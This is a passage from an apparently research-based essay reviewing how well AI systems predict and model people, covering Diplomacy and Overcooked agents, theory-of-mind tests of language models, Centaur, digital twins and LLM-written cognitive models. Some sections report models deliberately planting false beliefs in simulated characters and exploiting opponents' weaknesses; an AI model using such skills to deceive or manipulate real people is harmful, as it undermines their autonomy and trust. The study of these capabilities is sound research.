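Another agent in the tournament, trained to play as well as possible against the plain imitation of human play, came sixth. The imitation makes blunders that people seldom make, so an agent trained against it can learn to rely on them. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus did better partly because its model of people allowed for this, though the tournament gap between the two agents was not conclusive.

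### Sharing a kitchen

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry, whereas the two chefs in the video game Overcooked only cooperate, making and serving as many soups as they can. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. Both players get the same points.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play. They trained others with a model of a human partner, a small network that imitated recordings of people playing together. They had only about 16 recordings for each kitchen and set half aside for testing. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

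Some of the self-play agents' failures closely resembled the driver's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people who didn't until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one. An agent would stand waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each agent's own policy predicted what people did. The self-play agents predicted poorly, while the agents that imitated people did decently. This fairly directly supports premise 2, at least in shared cooking.

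The advantage of the human model was smaller with real people than in simulation. The researchers suspect this is because real people adapted. For example, they learned which route an agent kept taking with its soup and stayed out of its way. People seem to have learned some of an unfamiliar agent's habits within a few minutes, which is consistent with premise 3, though these agents were simple and did not change.

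The imitation may have helped only because it was erratic, so the agents trained with it had to cope with more varied situations. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that training with varied artificial partners can prepare an agent to work with people. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved three snapshots of each agent, taken before, halfway through and after training, and then trained a new agent to work with all 96. In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and this agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

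When the researchers removed the clumsy partners and trained an agent only with the finished versions, its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. An agent trained only with experts presumably doesn't learn how to respond when its partner wanders off or stands still, and people in these kitchens often stood still.

A driver trained this way would meet some partners who keep left and some who keep right, and would learn to watch the other car before choosing a side. So a system that starts without a model of people can still cooperate with them if it has learned to adjust to whoever it meets. This makes premise 2 less important in practice, but doesn't show that it is false.

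This result supports only limited conclusions. The researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the competing agent's model of people on half of them, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. All their partners tried to deliver as many soups as possible, which real people may not do.

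*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of this last problem. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions may decide to make only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method ignored what its partner was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The suggested remedy is to include training partners with various preferences, even ones that lower the score. But someone has to guess what people might prefer, which takes some knowledge of people.

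Researchers have continued to work on training with varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions led to better scores than an expert human partner did, and the statistical evidence for the difference was fairly weak. *CooT* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new partner during play.

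### Beating people without predicting them

In 2019, a program called Pluribus, which had learned by self-play, beat top professionals at multiplayer poker. According to DW's *No human could do that* (2022), the players said that no human would ever bet as it did, and one compared it to an alien. Eng Lim Goh, a technology executive at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told DW that people learn both to calculate and to read their opponents, whereas Pluribus learned to bluff by trial and error.

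Self-play is guaranteed to at least break even only in two-player contests, so nobody could be sure in advance that it would work in poker with more players. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute its success there to how adversarial poker is. A poker player doesn't need an ally, so Pluribus never had to match anyone else's conventions, and opponents who played badly mostly lost money to it.

Someone who wants to beat people at chess or poker can therefore concentrate on playing well. Driving among people, or working with them in an alliance or a kitchen, requires anticipating which of several reasonable things they will do, or at least noticing quickly and adjusting. Predicting a person's next move for its own sake is even harder, because it also requires anticipating their unreasonable choices.

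Even in a contest, though, knowing the opponent can help a great deal. After DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent solely to defeat it, and that agent won about 90% of the time. It had learned DORA's particular weaknesses, and might have done badly against anyone else. People have weaknesses too, and a program that merely plays well leaves many of them unexploited. We therefore can't learn much from its wins about how well it could predict people, or how much more often it could win if it did.

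## What language models already know about people

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with at least the written traces of human habits, whereas agents that learn by self-play have to pick up those habits later, if they ever do. That makes language models the hardest case for premise 2. Researchers have tested in several ways how well language models predict people, and the models do much better at some kinds of prediction than others.

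### How predicting text teaches about people

During training, a language model reads part of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers then adjust its connections to lower the surprisal of the token that actually comes next:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(next token | text so far)

A token's surprisal is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits if the probability was about one in a thousand. Training reduces average surprisal, so it tends to strengthen whatever helps the model predict what people actually wrote.

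Suppose that in a novel, Ruth moves a letter from her husband's desk to the piano while he is out. When he comes home to get it, the text continues "He went straight to the". A model that tracked only the letter's location would predict "piano", while one that represented the husband's beliefs would predict "desk" and would usually be right. Knowing what a passenger wants also makes it easier to continue their complaint to an airline, and knowing what a pamphlet's author believes, whether or not it is true, makes it easier to continue the pamphlet.

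A language model might also predict what characters do without representing their beliefs. Characters in stories usually look for things where they left them, and a model could learn just that pattern. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the term associative theory of mind for learned links between such cues and behaviour, and causal theory of mind for an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. Either would help a model predict ordinary stories. They should give different results on unusual ones, so researchers try to write stories that won't be in the model's training data.

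Predicting people well doesn't require a human-like architecture either. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives the example of a person who works out what a short computer program will print without translating it into machine instructions and carrying them out one by one, as a computer would. Similarly, a language model could predict human sentences by steps very different from the ones that produced them. A commenter listed many studies that found similarities between language models and human brains. The post's author answered that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole. Premise 2 doesn't depend on who is right, because it is about whether an AI can predict people, not how.

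### Tests of false belief

A test similar to the one with Sally and her ball works well as a written story. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. She reads the label. A model asked what Sam believes is in the bag should answer chocolate, but one that only repeated what the story says about the contents would answer popcorn.

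GPT-3 could pass tests like this, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that it failed when he made changes that would hardly trouble a person. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and the label shouldn't have misled her, but the model answered as if it had. Ullman concluded that the model had not really understood the principle behind the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes research that attributed many such errors to ignorance of the physical world instead. Language models have only read about transparent bags, and a model that doesn't realise Sam can see the popcorn will get her belief wrong even if it understands how beliefs work.

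By 2024, several groups, including Strachan and colleagues, had given language models tests from developmental psychology. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as showing that models often did as well as people or better on the stories in these tests, but that simple changes to the stories still made them fail.

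Newer models are harder to test because their training data may include Ullman's stories and the right answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on his principles. They tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. These models performed better on altered stories and wording. The researchers think the models had become more reliable at finding the right answer, not that they had acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

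### From what someone believes to what she will do

A model can infer from a test question about Sam's beliefs that those beliefs matter. Outside a test, it usually has to recognize this without such a question.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) examined the difference in *SimpleToM*, using 1,147 two-sentence stories, and have since extended the work to newer models. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. It is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable.

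| Model | Correct on what the person knows | Correct on what she will do | Correct on whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would get half the answers right. GPT-5 almost always recognised that people like Mary were unaware of the problem, but did worse than guessing when it judged what they had done. It seems to have often judged them as if they had known. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even after reasoning step by step, GPT-4o expected the neighbour to keep away and alert animal control.

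The test favours people somewhat. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human annotators agreed that everything in it worked as intended, and they discarded about two thirds of the stories. Also, a writer who mentions a hidden snake usually intends a character to find it, and a system that has read many stories may have learned to expect this. But a model that made the same mistake about real shoppers and neighbours would often predict their behaviour wrongly.

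The models often had the information they needed. When the researchers added a model's own answer about Mary's knowledge to the next question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the predictions and 84.1% of the judgements right. GPT-4o's accuracy on predictions also rose sharply, to 82.8%, but it still got most of the judgements wrong. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deciding whether and how deeply to think about someone's mind from drawing the right conclusion about it. On their account, reminding the model of its earlier answer helps because the model no longer has to make that decision itself.

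In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found something similar in smaller models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B predicted behaviour correctly in 28.9% of the stories without help, 63.2% with a reminder, and 69.7% with a reminder and some brief extra training on an answered example. When the researchers only showed it the answered example, its accuracy rose to 66.0% on predictions but fell from 26.2% to 14.0% on judgements. They caution that these gains don't prove the model had the knowledge all along, since the help may have supplied some of it.

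*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o applied the same principles in different settings. In one setting, a man chooses between a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away, and each may hold apples, oranges or both. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and each may be action, romance or a mixture. The researchers varied the man's preferences and beliefs in the same way in both settings, so each choice of fruit corresponded to a choice of film.

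In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple model of how people weigh their beliefs, their desires and the time or effort an action takes. But its predictions about fruit correlated only moderately with its predictions about films (0.48). Some difference is reasonable, because waiting 85 minutes is a greater burden than walking 50 steps. That explanation is less convincing for the correlation of only 0.18 when GPT-4o had to infer what the man liked from what he chose. GPT-4o could therefore predict people fairly well in each setting without one consistent theory of them. It dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

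### Steering and outguessing others

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting what others think or do from adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could act in ways that gave simulated characters particular beliefs. The models could move objects and send characters from room to room, but couldn't persuade them through conversation. To make a character named Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model might let her see it there, send her out and then move it.

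GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. The 40 people had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so they at least understood what to do. GPT-5's results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, even though the underlying task was the same. People and models all did better at giving a character true beliefs than false ones, since deceiving her requires controlling what she doesn't see.

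The characters in these tasks had no plans of their own, but Sohail and colleagues tested models against opponents who reacted. In the inspection game, a player repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The player has to anticipate inspections, knowing that the employer is also adapting. GPT-5 scored about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did badly until the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. As with the reminders about Mary, prompting the model to think about the other side helped a lot. Its average score per round rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.55 for people.

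The researchers programmed three opponents for rock-paper-scissors and told the human players that they were facing another person. The simplest opponent did no reasoning about the player's mind, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected it to do. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better, and it outscored people against all three. But GPT-5 may be worse at outguessing people than programs, because people get bored, change their minds and don't all reason to the same depth.

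### Centaur

Psychologists usually predict choices with models that specify a mechanism. Suppose someone keeps choosing between two slot machines. In one common model, she has an estimate *V* of what each machine pays, and she corrects it after every play:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the payout she has just received, and α is how strongly she reacts to it. Researchers estimate α from her earlier choices and predict that she will mostly choose the machine with the higher *V*. This can work well for slot machines, but it can't predict what she will remember from a list of words.

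In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many kinds of experiment at once by further training a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments, written out as text. They reported that the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. They wrote that it can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language".

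*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments and trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on them. In studies that were not in its training data, the model's predictions were 26% closer to the spread of people's actual answers than before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

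Centaur's critics question what its predictions show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including non-human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs alone could rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equivalent, much as Block's machine would pass for an intelligent speaker by drawing on a store of prepared conversations.

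These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the human mind. They matter less for premise 2, since someone who only needs to know which slot machine a person will choose can use Centaur without knowing why it works. But the lack of a mechanism makes it harder to tell when the predictions will fail. Researchers can apply the formula for *V* to payouts that no experiment has tried and work out which situations would break its assumptions, but they would have to test Centaur to find out where it fails.

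### Groups and individuals

In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of social science experiments. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects, often more reliably than human experts. It could do this even for unpublished studies, whose results it can't simply have remembered.

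Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 276 experiments on people in everyday settings, taken from well-known economics publications. Their system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly, but was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Because the results were already published, some of them may have been in the language model's training data.

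A model can forecast group behaviour well and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 100 people receive a letter from a charity and 60 of them donate. A forecast of 60% would be perfect for the group. But someone who knew only this figure would do best to predict that everyone would donate, and would be wrong about 40 people.

More generally, a person's answer to a question can be written as

*y*<sub>i</sub> = *m* + *d*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>

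where *m* is the group's average, *d*<sub>i</sub> is how person *i* usually differs from it, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is how her answer happens to vary on the day. Across a large group, the individual differences and daily variations roughly cancel out, so a forecaster only needs *m*. To forecast the effect of an experiment, she only needs to know how *m* will change. Predicting one person also requires *d*<sub>i</sub>, and even a perfect knowledge of that leaves *e*<sub>i</sub> unexplained. Text from millions of writers is a good source for *m*, but it contains little about *d*<sub>i</sub> for someone who has published nothing.

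Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by building digital twins. They give a language model a person's answers to many questions and have it answer new ones as she would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews several of these projects. One, Twin-2K-500, surveyed 2,058 Americans about their personalities, economic preferences and much else, and its twins were about 72% accurate. The researchers also divided this figure by how consistently people repeated their own answers when asked again, which gave 88%. The two figures imply that people gave the same answer about 82% of the time.

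A twin can score well with almost no information specific to the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for twins with a person's full set of answers and 0.746 for twins with only demographic facts such as age and sex, a difference that chance could easily explain. Random answers scored 0.629. The measure gives credit for near misses, which makes high scores easier to get. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, a twin that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75.

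Other twins did benefit from personal information. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins built from interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on questions from a long-running American social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographic facts alone. On economic games they reached only 0.66. An interview about someone's life probably reveals more about their politics than about how they would divide ten dollars with a stranger. The twins in *Funhouse Mirrors* answered questions unlike the ones used to build them, which may be why the extra detail helped them so little.

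Twins may be more useful if they can skip questions they are unsure about. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that let twins of online survey workers answer only when they were more than 75% confident, which was about half the time. Those answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That might be good enough for a low-stakes survey, but an error of one point can turn a neutral answer into mild support.

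A person's agreement with her own earlier answers is also a stricter standard than premise 2 requires. Her colleagues would get many of her answers wrong too, so we would have to compare an AI's predictions with theirs to find out whether it is at a disadvantage.

### When a better predictor is less like a person

Reading times suggest that language models don't necessarily become better models of people as they get better at predicting what people write. People tend to spend longer on words they didn't expect, so psychologists test whether words to which a language model assigns a low probability (high surprisal) also slow human readers down. In early studies, more powerful models did match reading times better.

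The trend then reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 13 models from two families and found that the larger ones predicted text better but reading times worse. Predictions from the larger models underestimated how long people would spend on names, perhaps because the models had memorised so many word sequences. After "Rutherford B.", a large model may give "Hayes" a probability close to 1, while many readers would slow down.

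In a later study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that most models matched readers best after training on about two billion tokens, and matched human expectations less closely with further training. Developers now use far more text than that. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best match comes from models resembling n-gram models, a much simpler kind that predicts each word from the few words before it.

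But these studies measured how closely a model's own predictions match a reader's. They didn't ask the models to predict how long a reader would pause at "Hayes". A model that can name the president might also have learned that most people can't, and so predict the pause quite well. Similarly, the actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's example could predict the drunks in the bar better if she stayed sober.

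GPT-5 shows the same difference in a test of the curse of knowledge. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked adults to estimate how likely someone with a false belief was to look for an object in each of several containers. Adults who knew where the object really was gave that container a higher probability, even though the person looking didn't know it was there. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI models. GPT-5 put almost all the probability on the container that fitted the person's belief and none on the true location.

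GPT-5 was therefore better than the adults at ignoring what it knew, but its own answer would be a poor guide to what they would say. To predict their answers, it would have to allow for a bias it didn't show here. A person who projects her own thinking onto others has the reverse problem, since she has the bias and must correct for it when she deals with a mind that lacks it. GPT-5's judgments of people like Mary suggest that it may also have this bias in some cases.

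Greater ability helps with some predictions more than others. Among the models Slater and colleagues tested, GPT-5 was much better than older ones at getting characters to hold particular beliefs. On Gu and colleagues' everyday stories, it predicted behaviour no better than GPT-4.5 and considerably worse than o1-preview. Training on the right data can matter more than general ability, as it did for Maia in chess and for Kolluri and colleagues' model, which outperformed GPT-4o.

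### Premise 2 after training on human text

A language model contains no information about people when training begins, because developers set its connections to random values. By the time people can use it, it can usually identify what someone believes and often predict what a group will do. Premise 2 is therefore false of language models if "begin" means when an AI starts dealing with people. Their model of people is also efficient in Sotala's sense, because predicting what Mary will do takes about as much computation as any other answer of the same length, although training took an enormous amount.

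The weaker claim that such an AI begins with a patchy model of people is better supported. Language models still sometimes fail to use what they know about someone's beliefs, and they have trouble predicting how one person will differ from similar people. Both weaknesses would limit an AI that had to deal with a particular opponent or colleague. They could shrink quickly, because a simple reminder removes much of the first and knowing the person for longer might reduce the second.

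Reinforcement learning could improve or weaken a language model's knowledge of people. Developers usually apply it to a network already trained on human text, so the model starts with that knowledge. But a reward for solving mathematics problems does nothing to preserve it. The Diplomacy agents that began by imitating people matched human moves less and less as self-play continued, and something similar could happen to a language model.

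The evidence so far is mixed on whether training models to reason improves their theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models were more robust than others on altered stories. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their counterparts without this training. It also reports that longer reasoning tended to go with failure, and that limiting its length helped. The extra training may make a model more careful without making it better informed about people. These studies don't show what would happen if developers continued the training for much longer, or if the rewards had nothing to do with people.

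An AI would most plausibly know little about people if it had learned entirely by reinforcement learning, without human text or recordings of human behaviour. None of today's leading AI systems was trained this way. Such an AI might still catch up quickly if it could learn to read and could learn well from text, because it would have access to much of the same writing that language models learned from.

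## Whether an AI could build its own tools for modelling people

Language models learned about people as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to premise 4, an AI that can alter itself could deliberately build specialised modules for understanding people. This would be worthwhile only if a specialised module worked better than the AI's general abilities, and the AI would also have to be capable of building one. The closest existing systems are language models that write programs to predict human choices, though people still set up the work.

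### Why a specialised part might do better

Sotala argues for modules on the grounds that a problem generally has infinitely many possible answers, and a mind with no bias towards the right kind will get lost among them. Many problems in computer science are intractable in general, but programmers can solve special cases quickly because those cases have some useful property. Sotala concludes that an efficient solution exploits whatever regularities the problem has.

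Suppose an AI must predict which of two slot machines someone will play next, and it can see her last ten plays. Each play has four possible results, since she chose one of two machines and it either paid out or didn't, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. An AI that treated every history as a separate case would hardly ever see the same one twice, so it would learn almost nothing. An AI that assumed only her last play mattered would have four cases to learn, and a few dozen plays might be enough, but more data wouldn't correct the assumption if it were false.

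Sotala thinks a mind that could design modules for particular tasks might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equal hardware. A module for designing modules would be especially valuable, because improving it would improve every module it made afterwards.

A specialised module could still deal with many subjects. Sotala cites Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who point out that even a rule of logic such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" works only on if-then statements. The form of the information a module takes in, and what it does with that information, define its domain. A module for people could therefore deal with voters, patients and chess players, if they all choose in ways that it can represent.

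Sotala comes close to describing such a module when he discusses communication. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach different concepts to the same words. He suggests a module that simulates many listeners' interpretations of a message, then adds caveats to rule out the wrong ones. For example, if patients are told to take two tablets a day, one will take both at breakfast and another will take them twelve hours apart. A module that predicted this would add "one in the morning and one at night".

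### A sense for code and a sense for people

One of Sotala's examples of a new module comes from Yudkowsky, who proposed a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, even though the light reaching the eye is quite different, because vision extracts what stays the same. A codic cortex would do this for programs. One program might find a Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it) by adding up from the start of the sequence, while another might work backwards, calling itself to find the two previous numbers. A mind with a codic cortex would perceive both as the same piece of code.

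A forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, explores what this would involve, starting with the simpler case of robot football. A program watches the field through a camera. It finds unusual pixels, groups them into shapes of one colour, recognises the shapes as robots, works out where they are on the field and tracks them. It throws away details such as the robots' texture because the AI doesn't need them. The post compares this process to translating from the language of images into the language the AI thinks in.

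For code, the poster suggests replacing a group of lines with a black box whose label says what the lines do, then grouping the boxes in the same way. Shortening the code is fairly easy, but the poster gets stuck on the labels, which have to describe what the code does and leave out how someone happened to write it.

A sense for people would have a similar job. A man who wants his neighbour to turn the music down may ask politely, bang on the wall or put his house up for sale. The module would have to recognise the same desire behind all three actions, and that a silent man might be content or furious.

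Labels for people are harder to test than labels for code. An AI could test its label for a piece of code by writing a new program from the label alone and checking that both programs give the same results. It can't check its understanding of a person in a similar way, because it can't put the same person through the same situation twice.

### A model kept apart from the AI's own mind

In his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect an AI to understand people by some means other than empathy. A person who enters a dark room can't use the visual part of her brain for hearing until the lights come back on. An AI running on ordinary computers could shut down its vision program, use the computing power for sound, and reload vision later. Yudkowsky asks why such an AI would force its own mind into a state like the one it wanted to predict. It could instead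 create a separate "mind-instance", perhaps with different algorithms that suit "that very dissimilar human", and avoid mixing the person's states with its own.

Modelling people with a separate program would remove one cause of egocentric errors, because that program would never have contained the AI's own beliefs and preferences. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus did something similar on a small scale when it modelled the other players.

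But the AI can't learn what to put in the model just by separating the two. If it writes the program from its own mistaken ideas about people, the program will make the same mistakes. To find out which ideas are wrong, the AI needs records of what people have done.

### From records to a working predictor

To build a predictor, an AI would have to choose what to predict, obtain data about people and propose candidate models. It would then score the models on human choices it hadn't used to build them, keep the best one, try to improve it, and use it in planning.

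Suppose Anna is playing the slot machines, A and B, and the AI has written three programs to predict her choices. The first treats each choice as a coin toss. The second assumes that she acts from habit, and gives an 80% chance that she will play the same machine again. The third assumes that she reacts to results, and gives an 80% chance that she will stay with a machine if it has just paid out and an 80% chance that she will leave it if it hasn't.

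Anna has just played A and won. She then plays A, B, B, B and A, winning only on the second of these plays. The table gives the probability that each program assigned to what she did.

| Anna's choice | The play before | Coin | Habit | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A paid | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | A didn't pay | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | B paid | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | B didn't pay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
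| A | B didn't pay | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All five, multiplied | | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.082 |

The reaction program scores highest, with 2.6 times the coin's probability. The habit program comes last even though it favoured the right machine three times out of five, because it gave the wrong machine a high probability the other two times.

Five choices are very few, and a program with adjustable numbers can fit them by luck. Researchers often correct for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better:

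BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *L* is the probability the program gave to all the choices together, *n* is the number of choices and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. If the AI had picked 80% to fit these five choices, the reaction program would have one parameter and score 6.6, hardly better than the coin's 6.9. If Anna made 100 choices and the program gave the higher probability to the machine she chose in 80 of them, it would score 105 against the coin's 139, a convincing lead.

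### Language models that write the candidates

Researchers tried to automate the search for such programs before language models could help. *Heuristic search of heuristics* describes a method that evolves candidate strategies from a set of basic mental operations and compares their performance with human participants'. Language models can now propose the candidates, using the psychology and programming in their training data.

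Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, combined a language model with an evolutionary search. They used records of three species learning from rewards, and the resulting programs outperformed the best existing models for each species. The species were humans, rats and fruit flies, according to a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025). Many researchers had already worked hard on modelling this kind of task, so the existing models were not easy to beat.

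*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) follows Anna's example closely. The researchers gave a language model a description of an experiment, some participants' choices and a simple template, and asked it to write three different models as Python functions. Ordinary software then fitted each function's parameters to a second group of participants and calculated its BIC. The researchers showed the language model its best attempt so far and told it to keep trying. After ten rounds, they used a third group to compare the language model's best function with the best model from the psychology literature. The work took at most eight hours per type of task on four graphics processors.

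| Task | Best human-made model (BIC) | Best generated model (BIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options with several features | 52.0 | 39.4 |
| Learning which of two options pays | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Planning two steps ahead | 437.4 | 432.5 |
| Remembering which response goes with which picture or symbol | 275.2 | 267.3 |

The generated models had the lower average score in every task, but the difference in planning could easily be due to chance. In the choice task, part of the gain comes from using fewer parameters. Rmus and colleagues report that the human-made model needed four parameters to cover the different ways people weigh features, while the generated model needed only one and so received a smaller penalty.

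In the learning task, participants received only the payout of the option they chose, but they also saw what the other option would have paid. Unlike the human-made model, the best program for this task kept a separate running estimate of what the rejected option would have paid. The researchers interpret this estimate as a record of regret and relief. The program also let an option's value fade while the person wasn't choosing it.

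Rmus and colleagues also compared the programs with Centaur, which they used as an estimate of how well these choices could be predicted. In the learning task, the program's error score was about half of Centaur's (26 against 54), so Centaur's predictions were far from the best possible. The scores were much closer in the other tasks.

Existing research probably helped the language models a great deal. The winning program for planning resembled a candidate from the study that supplied the data. The researchers found no sign that the language model had memorised that data, but it could still have drawn on decades of published work on how people learn. An AI trained without human writing would have had to come up with these ideas itself.

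### Modelling people's mistakes

People's mistakes are a harder test, as they were for Leela in chess. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would make the program produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept those that gave that answer.

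The edited programs reproduced about half of the wrong answers. In one puzzle, the right method was to try eight rotations and reflections and choose the one that fitted the surrounding cells. Some people seem to have used a single fixed flip or rotation instead. The programs for wrong answers were generally shorter than the correct programs, by more than the editing method alone could explain, so people may simplify a rule that is hard to find or check.

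A search through all 16 million or so single-line edits to the human-written programs reproduced only about a quarter of the wrong answers to those puzzles. The language model did about twice as well with far fewer attempts, partly because it could change several lines at once. This supports Sotala's point about getting lost among possible solutions, but here a general-purpose system narrowed them down.

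LeGris and colleagues had to know a person's wrong answer before they could look for a program that produced it, so they explained mistakes but didn't predict them. To predict mistakes, an AI would have to know in advance which simplification someone would make. LeGris and colleagues also say that their programs don't describe how a person arrived at a rule.

### Working out beliefs and routines

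Outside the laboratory, an AI would rarely have data on hundreds of similar choices by the same person. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes a small model of a person for each question about a story. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she begins to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

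A language model first proposes which facts and mental states matter, such as the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. It then estimates how probable each is given the others, and the system combines these estimates into an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. Kavya's actions help settle this case, because a florist would be unlikely to put roses in a bouquet if she knew a monkey had chewed them.

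Across five collections of such questions, the system got 80.9% right, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, got 63.4% when it answered directly. The system got 82.7% when the researchers specified the models by hand, so automating that step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might gain less from the added structure.

Zhang and colleagues' system scores each model of a person by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. It doesn't check the model against what the person does next, so a model that was certain but wrong would score well. If the program had to predict Anna's choices, wrong predictions would soon lower that model's score.

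It is sometimes possible to predict what people will do without working out their beliefs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone stepping onto a pedestrian crossing. A driver can predict what she will do without knowing where she is going or what food she likes. The researchers had a language model write several short programs that might explain a person's observed actions. Their system then weighted the programs by how well they matched those actions, much as in Anna's example, and used them to predict what the person would do next.

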